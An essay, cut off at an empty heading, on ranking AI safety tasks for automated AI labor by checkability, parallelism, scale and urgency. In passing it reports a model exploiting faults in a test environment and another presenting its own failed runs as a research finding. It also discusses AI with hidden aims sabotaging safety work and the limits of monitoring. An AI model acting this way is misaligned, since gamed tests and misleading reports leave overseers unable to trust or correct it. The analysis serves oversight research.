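# Which AI safety tasks best suit automated AI labor: criteria for ranking them

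## Why AI labor has to be divided among safety tasks

AI labor is research, engineering or other cognitive work that AI systems do. AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control, requires a lot of cognitive work. This includes finding software flaws before attackers do, testing new models for dangerous abilities, and learning how to train systems that do what people intend. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI companies now use AI systems for much of their own research, and many plans for a safe transition to more powerful AI rely on the same systems to take over much of the safety work too, but most don't specify which safety tasks should get AI labor first.

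The supply of AI labor is already large by human standards. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. At Anthropic, the AI model Claude led about 26 percent of AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. The supply is also growing fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that the number of AI workers at a given level of ability could rise about 25-fold a year, because running a model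 gets about ten times cheaper each year and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.

### What limits the supply

Even so, every hour of AI labor uses computing power, or compute, that a company could instead use to train its next model or sell to customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) drew up compute accounts for an imaginary AI company to show what a public disclosure might look like. The company uses 64 percent of its compute for research that makes AI more capable, 19 percent for customers, and 4 percent for all other research, including safety research. When Larsen and Dean cut capabilities research to 19 percent, most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises to 51 percent, while the share for other research rises only to 11 percent. The figures are illustrative,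 but they show that compute taken from capabilities research does not automatically go to safety research.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model of the same three-way split. Extra compute for safety research has to come from either customers or capabilities research. New capabilities arrive on the same dates if it comes from customers, whereas taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait for better services. Under the baseline assumptions, where development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, early safety research using compute taken from customers lowers the chance to 51 percent. The percentages are only as reliable as the model's calibration, but the trade-off does not depend on it.

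Money is a second limit. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, for the research group Epoch AI) estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Few safety organizations can compete with budgets of that size. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking on technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that more than 80 percent of the foundation's grant money paid human salaries. Within a few years, she said, most of it might be better spent on renting AI labor. But a company well ahead of its competitors might keep its best models to itself, or might value its own compute so highly that no outsider could afford the price. A foundation can partly protect itself against rising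 prices by owning chips, or shares that rise with the cost of compute, but this does not give it access to models that a company won't share.

Human supervision is also limited. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. Automated supervision can stand in for some of the missing people, but it uses compute. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes one example. Cotra sees a dilemma, because people slow the work down if they check everything but hand the AI systems the power to take over if they don't.

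### Redirecting AI labor at crunch time

Companies already use AI labor to improve AI, and Cotra expects that AI systems will at some point do all or nearly all of that research. Progress that would otherwise take ten years or more might then take one or two. Crunch time is the possibly short period between that point and the arrival of AI too powerful to control, and she thinks it might last about twelve months by default. Her plan is to notice when crunch time begins and then redirect as much AI labor as possible from improving AI to protective work. AI systems would help align their successors, patch software, prepare for new diseases and broker agreements, and each generation would do the same for the next.

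Cotra would rather the world took ten years or more over the transition than one, and she does not offer this plan as a substitute for slowing down. All AI labor could go into making better AI, or none could, which would be a pause. Her plan allows for any share in between, and it also gives a pause a purpose.

Cotra argues that nobody should wait for crunch time to use AI that can already help. But having little time left changes which tasks are worth starting, since some have long lead times that no amount of labor will shorten. Systems that are good at AI research can also work on the gaps in their own abilities, so a company could build, for example, a model that is good at biodefense when existing models are not.

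The plan to redirect AI labor to safety work requires a period when AI is very useful for safety but not yet uncontrollable. If AI passes from one stage to the other in days or weeks, there will be no labor to redirect. The plan would also fail if AI systems excelled at AI research but little else, because they would hasten the danger without helping to prevent it.

A more basic worry is whether the AI systems doing the work can be trusted. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that alignment might be the worst use of AI labor, because it means asking a system to fix itself when nobody knows whether it is helping or undermining the work. Cotra disagreed, arguing that a system with hidden aims might want to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon, and would then have as much reason to botch biodefense as alignment research. If she is right, distrust is a reason to check AI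 systems' output in every field, and it favors one field over another only where sabotage is easier to catch.

Cotra thinks the most likely failure is that the companies never make the switch. As an illustration, she imagines a company with AI labor equivalent to 100,000 very capable people that puts perhaps 100 of them on AI safety. That could still be more safety labor than the company had before, but it would be only 0.1% of the total. She had no real figure to use because the companies' safety plans, which all give AI a part in making later AI safe, contained no "quantitative claims" about the share of AI labor that would go to safety.

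Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since reported that about 6 percent of the company's compute for AI research and development went to safety research over one week in July 2026. Within the research and development that AI itself performs, safety's share of compute was about 12 percent. Compute is convenient to count because it is among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify, according to Anthropic, as quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

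The 12 percent is the closest available figure to the share Cotra asked about, and it is more than a hundred times the share in her illustration. It probably understates the effort, because Anthropic left out work that serves both capability and safety, and because safety research generally needs less compute than training a frontier model. But it covers one company in one week, when Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Cotra worries about what will happen to the share later, when competitors are close and a company loses some of its lead with every unit of labor it moves to safety. OpenAI has said it will commit 20 percent of its compute to long-term safety research, but ConductAtlas, a site that annotates company policies, notes that the text does not define how the company measures compute or over what period.

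Any such share also depends on what counts as safety research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works even when companies reframe their work to escape a limit. They accept that it will sometimes class harmless work as capabilities research, because they think missing actual capabilities research is worse.

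The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* (2025) framed the same idea before Cotra's interview. It describes two feedback loops. In one, AI labor makes AI more capable, and the more capable AI does the next round of work. In the other, AI labor makes it possible to use more capable AI safely, and that AI does more safety work. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop. Carlsmith calls the period when AI can radically improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity the "sweet spot", and adds that it may fall in different places for different tasks. AI might be able to help with coordination, for instance, before it can do alignment research. As Carlsmith understands them, however, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold that AI labor will not be safe and useful enough until people with enhanced abilities have made radical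 progress on alignment, which would require a long pause. Carlsmith takes the difficulty seriously but thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labor before seriously trying to use it.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has a wider scope. It covers tools for foreseeing problems and reaching agreements, as well as tools aimed at particular risks. It mainly argues that although markets will eventually build most useful applications, when AI is improving quickly, a few months' head start could put a protective ability in place before the dangerous one it guards against. It adds that a group can often speed up a protective tool alone, whereas delaying a dangerous one may take wide agreement. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* describes a policy version of redirection,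 in which government would encourage companies to move resources into safety, resilience or the spread of existing AI if automated AI research crosses a set risk threshold.

### Five fields and four criteria

The protective work in these proposals falls largely into five fields.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend. A typical task is to design and run an experiment to test whether a new training method makes a model more honest.

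Cyber defense protects computer systems against intrusion and sabotage by people or AI. An AI agent might find a flaw in the code that controls a power grid and write a patch before an attacker finds the flaw.

Biosecurity is protection against dangerous pathogens, natural or engineered. It includes screening synthetic DNA orders so that nobody can buy the parts of a pandemic virus, and physical work such as stockpiling masks.

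Model evaluation means testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or bad behavior. Much of the work is building the tests, such as a set of realistic hacking problems that show how far a new model could get in an attack.

Coordination, the broadest of the five, is work that helps companies, governments and the public make good decisions together and keep their agreements. Forethought's example is searching through many possible agreements and estimating what different coalitions would think of each.

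How well a task in any of these fields repays AI labor depends on four criteria:

1. Checkability: how cheaply and reliably someone can judge the output, compared with the cost of producing it.
2. Parallelism: how far many workers can do the task at once, without steps that must wait for earlier ones.
3. Returns to scale: how much extra safety comes from extra labor, and where the gains flatten.
4. Urgency: how soon the work has to start if its results are to arrive in time.

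Versions of these criteria already appear in the proposals. Forethought advises people to automate tasks that are worth scaling up, self-contained with clear inputs and outputs, and within reach of current systems. Cotra expects AI to be best where feedback comes quickly, as in programming, where it is easy to check whether code runs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, and slower progress where experiments are expensive or slow.

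### Importance, suitability and marginal value

People who argue over where AI labor should go are often judging tasks by different measures. A task's importance is how much depends on getting it done. Its suitability is how much useful, trustworthy output it yields per unit of AI labor. Its marginal value is how much safety the next unit of labor would add, given the labor already devoted to it. Marginal value should determine where the next unit goes. It is roughly the trustworthy output per unit of labor multiplied by the safety that the next piece of output adds.

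The best use of agent labor can change even when each task's importance and its suitability for agents stay the same. Suppose that a thousand agent-days of alignment research yield one result that researchers can trust, while the same labor in cyber defense yields a hundred sound patches, making cyber defense far more suitable. If the alignment result adds 50 points on some scale of safety and each patch adds 1, the labor adds 50 points in alignment or 100 in patching, so it should go to patching. Some months later, the serious flaws have been fixed and another patch adds only 0.2 points. The same labor would now add 20 points in patching, less than the 50 in alignment research, although secure software matters as much as before and the agents write patches just as well.

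Carlsmith calls automated alignment research the most important application of AI labor. This claim is about importance, and it would hold even if AI turned out to be poor at the work. Cotra addresses suitability when she says that if AI proves very good at mathematics, funders should perhaps shift toward mathematical kinds of safety research, because they could get much more of it done. Both claims can be right, but it is a mistake to substitute one criterion for the other. The more likely mistake is to treat whatever AI does well, which is often whatever people can easily check, as the work most worth doing. Cotra's figure of a hundred safety workers in 100,000 concerns marginal value, since moving another hundred would double the labor on safety and take only about 0.1% from everything else.

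## How easily the outputs can be checked

When an AI agent looks for software flaws, its results are easy to check. If it claims that a program crashes on a certain input, anyone can run the program on that input and see. Fuzzy tasks are harder to check because they have no clear criteria for success and human judgment of the results is unreliable. For instance, experts disagree about which lines of alignment research will matter for AI systems that do not exist yet, so they would also disagree about whether an AI system had chosen well among them. Most safety work falls between these two extremes.

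### Training, work and delivery

Checking matters first in training, because AI companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task suitable for this kind of training: people agree on what a good solution is, a scorer can judge a solution within seconds, it can judge many solutions at the same time, the score closely tracks a solution's quality, and the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei puts so much weight on speed because neural networks learn most when they can take many steps with plenty of information in each. Proposing a healthier diet is a task with almost none of these properties. Anyone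 can propose a diet in a sentence, but it takes years to find out whether it makes people healthier.

Checking also matters while the AI system is working. An agent that can test its own output can find and fix its mistakes, so it loses only some time to a bad decision, while an agent that can't notice a mistake will keep building on it. Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check, relies heavily on self-testing. It works on a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of unit size, and scores its candidate solutions automatically. Most of the candidates can be poor, because one good one is enough and the score identifies it.

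When an AI system delivers its work, a person or an institution has to decide whether to install the patch, publish the finding or release the model. By then the system has usually fixed the faults its own tests could reveal, so the remaining faults are the ones those tests missed. If the system has hidden aims, some of the remaining faults may be deliberate. So a task can go very well in training and while the system is doing the work, and still leave whoever has to decide without good grounds for accepting the result.

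### Large tasks that AI can test for itself

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research concluded that testing its own work had taken AI much further than he had expected. His article, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, covers software engineering ("SWE") tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, especially those that need no ideas beyond what is already on the internet, such as writing a faster replacement for an existing program. The AI first writes a set of tests, then keeps changing its program to pass more of them until the budget runs out. Several AI systems can write tests separately, so that a mistake in one set does not ruin the project.

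Greenblatt sorts tasks into a hierarchy with three steps:

1. tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, so that the AI can check its own work as it goes;
2. tasks that a company can readily score for training and evaluation, but that the AI cannot easily check for itself;
3. tasks that are harder for anyone to check.

To him, AI performance seems to drop much more between the first step and the second than between the second and the third. If he is right, performance suffers more when an AI system can no longer test its own work than when it also loses a good training signal.

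Greenblatt describes the size of these tasks using a measure from METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, regardless of how long the AI takes. METR's own suite has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

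Greenblatt estimates that AI systems' 50 percent time horizon is about 20 times longer on easily verified software tasks that need no new ideas than on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of about 4, and he now finds a factor well above 100 plausible. If a system's horizon on METR's tasks were one eight-hour day, a factor of 20 would make it about a working month. METR also scores its tasks automatically, so a clear scoring rule alone cannot explain the gap. Greenblatt attributes most of it to the mix of tasks, including how far an agent can check its own progress and improve in small steps. He thinks horizons on randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

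Greenblatt's estimate rests on demonstrations by others, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, and on his own trials. In two of these trials, he gave AI agents software projects that might take people 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the resulting programs came close to or beat a large closed-source product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but seemed likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. The code quality was low. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and he had to remind the agents of their priorities and nudge them to keep going. But the agents' poor choices did not ruin the projects, because the agents could always run the tests again.

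Easy checking helped much less when the task needed good ideas. On one hard AI research problem, the agents had to improve something that people had already optimized well. They made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. Poor judgment was also the biggest obstacle in Greenblatt's attempts to automate safety research.

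The horizon also depends on how often the AI has to succeed. As of March 2026, Greenblatt put the 50 percent horizon on these tasks between a month and several years, and the 90 percent horizon much lower. For the end of 2026, he forecast years to decades at 50 percent, but only roughly hours or days at 90 percent. The 50 percent figure is often the useful one for checkable tasks, because people can discard the failures. When a task is fuzzy, nobody knows which attempts failed, so the AI must succeed much more often for its work to be useful, and the tasks it can do at that rate are far shorter.

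Epoch AI and METR have since measured performance on such tasks more systematically. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from June 2026, an AI agent rebuilds an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human help, for $2,600.

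These results fit the lower part of Greenblatt's range. The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. The models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they did seem to have memorized, but Epoch AI cannot rule out that memorization helped. METR had hoped to add the tasks to its own suite. A reply from METR's side under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says that the tasks turned out to be unlike those already in the suite. One would expect this if easily tested projects are a distinct kind of task.

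AI does noticeably worse on ordinary professional work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards for employees. The best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. The code ran, so a test of the code alone would not have caught the error. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the next generation of models, and none met the standard for employees either.

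### How much of the accepted work is good

A small model shows how much depends on the check. Suppose that a share p of an AI system's outputs is good. Good outputs pass the check at rate s, and bad outputs pass it at rate f. Then the good outputs that pass make up a share ps of everything the system produces, and the bad outputs that pass make up (1 − p)f. The share of accepted work that is good is

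ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.2 and s = 0.9, this comes to 96 percent when f = 0.01 and 43 percent when f = 0.3. The AI system is equally good in both cases, but people can rely on nearly everything they accept with the first check and less than half of what they accept with the second. The table gives these two cases and three others, all with illustrative numbers.

| Outputs that are good (p) | Good outputs that pass (s) | Bad outputs that pass (f) | Accepted work that is good |
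|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 1% | 96% |
| 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| 20% | 45% | 1% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 30% | 92% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% |

Passing a check multiplies the odds that an output is good by s/f. When p is 0.2, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the two checks in the top rows multiply them by 90 and 3, respectively.

In the third row, the check rejects more than half of the good work, yet the quality of the accepted work hardly falls. If AI labor is plentiful, that loss matters little, so it is usually worth making a check stricter even if it rejects a lot of good work. In the last row, only one output in fifty is good, and a check that stops 99 percent of bad work still leaves more than a third of the accepted work bad. Fields in which AI rarely succeeds therefore need much better checks than fields in which it usually does.

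More AI labor doesn't change these percentages, since it adds good and bad work in the same proportion. Retrying can even make things worse when an agent cannot do the task. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on around a third and failed every time on another third. Suppose each failed attempt at a task the agent cannot do has a 10 percent chance of passing the check. After ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is about 65 percent. A system that retries until something passes will tend to deliver wrong answers on the tasks that are too hard for it.

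Reviewers' time also limits how much good work gets accepted. If reviewers have H hours and each check takes c hours, they can check H/c outputs and accept (H/c)ps good ones, however many more are waiting. With 1,000 hours of review a week and two hours per check, they can check 500 outputs, and if p = 0.2 and s = 0.9, they accept 90 good ones. Once the AI system produces 500 outputs a week, doubling its labor only lengthens the queue. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus, whose rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker," sees this happening to scientific journals, where AI can generate a paper in minutes but each submission takes hours to review.

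Even a poor automatic check can relieve the shortage if it comes before the reviewers. If the AI system's outputs first go through the weak check in the table's second row, 43 percent of those reaching the reviewers are good instead of 20 percent, and the same 500 reviews yield about 193 good outputs instead of 90. The AI system has to produce about 1,190 outputs a week to keep the reviewers supplied, so the extra labor becomes useful again. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If people overlook the same faults that the automatic check misses, the gain in reliability is smaller. Anthropic's monitoring, in which people read only a tiny share of the flagged transcripts, similarly depends on what the automatic stages let through.

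### Cheap checks and valid checks

A check is easy if it takes little time and money compared with producing the output. It is valid if passing it is good evidence of the quality people want. Many easy checks are proxy measures, which people use in place of the thing they want to measure, such as a benchmark score in place of safety. In the formula, f has to be the rate at which work that is bad for its real purpose passes the check. For example, a program can pass every test and still be bad for its real purpose.

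METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compares the two kinds of quality. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers had already done these tasks and written tests for them, which the agent could not see. The agent's code passed all the tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's solutions and judged that none could be merged into the projects without changes.

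Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that had passed. The original tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's work was still useful. Four solutions is a small sample, and these two projects have unusually strict standards.

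A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had similar results. Maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular software benchmark. In the formula's terms, if the tests are the check and the maintainers' decision is the standard, only about half of the accepted work was good. Unlike human developers, the agents could not revise their work after comments, and METR does not regard the result as a fundamental limit on their abilities.

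Whether a check is valid depends on what the work is for. The tests in METR's experiment were fairly good at checking whether the code computed the right result, but bad at checking whether others could maintain it. MirrorCode largely avoids this problem because its goal is to reproduce a program's output exactly, which is what its tests measure.

AI systems can also make a check less valid by learning to get around it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the test environment so often that METR did not consider any of its estimates of the model's time horizon robust. So f can rise when a more capable system works against the same tests, or when the same system works against them for longer. Epoch AI took precautions against this in MirrorCode. It hides about a third of the tests so that an agent cannot pass by storing the right answers, and it scores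 the finished program in a separate environment that does not contain the original program. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the final version. The work of building a valid check includes taking such precautions.

In research, a check can mislead everyone even when nobody cheats. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* gives an example from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by working out what its internal parts compute. A few years ago, many new researchers entered the field. With the methods of the time, they could explain perhaps 40 to 60 percent of a behavior, measured by how well their explanation reproduced the network's original performance. The results looked interesting, and the field seemed to be advancing quickly. But what matters for safety may only show up once an explanation covers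 99 percent or more, because a network could do something dangerous in the part that the explanation leaves out.

The researchers did well on a measure that was easy to use, but they did not understand the problem well enough to know how much their progress mattered. Checking for false findings or sabotage would not have revealed this, because there were none. The field corrected itself, partly because other researchers objected. The essay warns that the same thing could happen on a larger scale with AI labor, because AI will probably get better than people at engineering before it gets better than them at conceptual research. The number of plausible results would then grow much faster than anyone's ability to tell which ones matter. This could happen even if people kept all the conceptual work for themselves and used AI only to run experiments.

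Some tasks become easier to check if people do more work beforehand. Wei points out that a competition mathematics problem is trivial to check with an answer key, and that a thorough set of tests saves people from reading code line by line. This preparation may take a lot of work, but it is worthwhile when thousands of outputs go through the same check. People can also find out how valid a quick check is by applying a more laborious one to a sample, as METR did when its staff read the agent's solutions. Neither approach works well for fuzzy tasks, which have no answer key and no laborious check that everyone trusts, so f remains unknown. METR raises the possibility of using AI judges in place of automatic scores on such tasks, but people would still need to compare the judges' verdicts with a standard they trust.

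### Whether checking is easier than producing

Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this "verifier's law" and cites as evidence that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. He notes, however, that a benchmark that is slow or difficult to score would struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore shows that AI learns checkable tasks well, but it offers little evidence about how quickly AI learns other tasks.

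Wei writes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. He does not go as far as the many people who believe that checking work is generally easier than doing it, and who conclude that it is safe to delegate work to AI and inspect the results.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against the broader belief that solutions are easier to verify than to generate. He thinks the belief comes from computer science, where most experts believe that many problems in a class called NP are much harder to solve than to verify. But NP consists, roughly, of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so it can't show that verification is easier in general. As a counterexample from outside NP, Wentworth points out that anyone can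 write a computer program that halts, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

In the discussion below the essay, one commenter argued that everyday life gives better support for the belief that checking work is easier than doing it. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit. The commenter added that a customer doesn't have to accept every program that might be correct. If the customer can't tell whether a program halts, they can ask for one that obviously does.

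Wentworth answered that this is unsafe when the producer may be trying to deceive, because an adversary will look for work that seems obviously fine to the customer but isn't. He added that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. The commenter accepted the point about software but thought AI could help check it. He argued that a person may never find a well-hidden flaw alone, but can usually confirm it once another AI system has pointed it out. As evidence he cited a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and said laypeople can recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone shows them where to look. Wentworth was not reassured, because the known examples would not include flaws that nobody could recognize.

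Another participant asked what happens when the AI systems stop finding flaws. A single example proves that a flaw exists, and people can check it by running the attack. But no number of examples can prove that no flaws remain, because that claim covers every possible input. So people can rely on AI labor to find flaws, in software or in other AI systems, much sooner than they can rely on it to certify that there are none. Repairing each flaw improves the system but does not show whether serious ones remain.

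People can sometimes make outputs easier to check by changing what they ask for. For example, they can ask for software with a formal proof, which a computer can check and which covers every input within its assumptions. A more modest change is to restrict the output's format. One commenter noted that it is hard to verify that a stranger's web code is harmless, so most websites let users write only in a much simpler format, in which harmful code is easier to rule out.

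## How much more workers help: parallel work and returns to scale

A company can run as many copies of an AI agent as it has compute for, so it matters how much more a thousand agents would achieve on a task than ten would. That depends partly on how quickly they finish, which is determined by how well the work divides among them, and partly on how much safety the finished work adds. A slow project that few agents can help with might protect far more people than one that a thousand agents could finish in a day.

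### Parallel and serial work

*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* calls research parallel when it has many threads on which people can make progress without much overlap. A lot of experimental safety research is parallel. For example, a team that studies how models behave can start a new training run without waiting for other teams or learning much about their projects. Research is serial when everything else depends on solving a central problem that nobody can break into pieces, often because nobody understands it well enough. The essay classes most theoretical work on the nature of intelligence as serial.

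The number of dependencies between tasks is separate from the length of each task. Many agents can build AI training environments at once, because no environment depends on another, but each one still takes a long time to build. Length matters because an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The essay cites a forecasting model under which AI would need a time horizon of 130 work years to replace the programmers of a company trying to build human-level AI. Even if replacing alignment researchers requires an equally long time horizon, AI could speed up some alignment research far sooner, provided that people can split it into tasks of a couple of hours.

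The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made an argument in 1967 about computers with many processors that applies equally well to teams of agents. Suppose that N workers can divide a share q of a task evenly among themselves, and that one worker has to do the rest in sequence. Then the team finishes faster than a single worker by a factor of

speedup = 1 / ((1 − q) + q/N)

Suppose a task would take one agent 100 days, and 95 of those days are work that can be split among many agents. A thousand agents finish the divisible part in a little over two hours, but the other five days of work still take five days, so the whole task goes about 20 times faster. If 50 of the 100 days are divisible, a thousand agents only double the speed.

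| Share of the task that is parallel | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

When labor is plentiful, reorganizing a task so that more of it can be done in parallel is worthwhile. A project that is 95 percent parallel speeds up very little when its team grows from 100 agents to 1,000, but if someone finds a way to make it 99 percent parallel, the same 1,000 agents finish it more than four times as fast. Faster agents also help because they shorten the serial part too, except for time spent waiting for something like a training run.

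### Duplicated effort

Amdahl's formula assumes that no two workers do the same thing. The economist Charles Jones dropped that assumption in his models of economic growth, in which L researchers working at the same time count as only L to the power λ, with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers do 10 times as much work. If λ is 0.8, they do about 40 times as much. Both values are illustrative, and the right one will differ between tasks.

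With λ at 0.5, a thousand agents count as about 32, so they speed up the 95 percent parallel task by a factor of 12.5 instead of 19.6. Serial steps delay a project but waste little labor, because a company can move the idle agents to another project in the meantime. Duplicated work uses up labor without adding output, so it directly lowers a task's suitability, which is its output per unit of labor. A mostly serial task can still be a good use of AI labor if it starts early enough.

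It's unclear whether AI agents duplicate one another's work more than people do. Copies of one model will probably tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ. But they could also reduce duplication by checking a shared record of who is doing what every few minutes, which few human researchers would be willing to do.

### How short a stint can be

One reply to Greenblatt's article on large software tasks offers another way to measure how well a task can be divided. Greenblatt used the time one expert would need to complete the task. The commenter instead imagined a project with an unlimited supply of people, who each work on it for a few hours or days and then leave for good, and asked how short those stints could be before the project failed.

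For rebuilding an existing program, they could be short. A newcomer picks a test that the new program fails, looks at how the original behaves, writes the missing piece and reruns the tests to check that nothing else broke. The search for software flaws also divides well, since people can look in different places and then concentrate on the best leads. By this measure, the commenter thought, the horizon on Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week, where Greenblatt had talked of months or more. A huge team of such newcomers would probably write messy code with many mistakes wherever the tests had gaps, and AI agents' code has roughly these faults. If this is right, agents do well on enormous software projects mainly because the work is easy to divide, and they would do much worse on a project of the same size that couldn't be split among newcomers.

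Greenblatt thought the horizon was reasonably likely to be only a few days on this measure. He wanted to cap total labor at perhaps 100 times what the task would normally take, because otherwise a task might count as divisible even if it took a million people. He also thought a one-week horizon would mean much more on the new measure than on the old one, and could be enough to speed up AI research a lot.

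Greenblatt added that AI agents are already far better than people at picking up a complicated project from written notes. A person who needs six hours to catch up does two hours of useful work in an eight-hour shift, while an agent that catches up in half an hour does seven and a half. Some tasks that are hopeless for a large group of people may therefore be practical for a large group of agents, as long as someone has written down what the next agent needs to know. But much of what a good researcher knows about a fuzzy problem is not written down.

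### Two machine-checked proofs

Two mathematical projects from 2026 show that dozens of AI agents can divide a very large job this way. Both formalized a known proof, which means rewriting it in a language called Lean so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and mathematicians had expected the job to take years. Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43 million lines.

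The work divided so well partly because Lean lets an agent use a theorem that nobody has proved yet. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Fermat agents worked. It stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so one agent can build on a statement while another is still trying to prove it. If each of a hundred theorems depends on the one before, people working from the bottom up would have to prove them one at a time. On the platform, a hundred agents can work on them all at once. A false statement would undermine everything built on it, so other agents usually checked each statement before anyone worked on a proof.

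A researcher who needs one experiment's result to choose the next experiment can rarely assume the result and carry on. A team with many agents could prepare for both outcomes of a yes-or-no experiment, but the number of cases doubles with each further step, so preparing ten steps ahead would mean planning for 1,024 cases.

Even the Fermat project ran into serial steps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on day 9 the agents had finished all sixteen steps of one part of the argument, but that part was still incomplete because it depended on a single foundational result that nobody had proved. Two of the deepest parts remained incomplete until the last evening. When an agent proved the last open statement, at 10 p.m. on day 11, the proofs of everything that depended on it, including the theorem itself, were complete within seconds.

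The agents were also poor judges of how long the hard steps would take. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, and they finished it that night. A step they had estimated at "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the difficult part. Ranking tasks by how serial they look is likely to produce similar errors, though in other projects the hard steps may well take longer than estimated.

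### The cost of coordination

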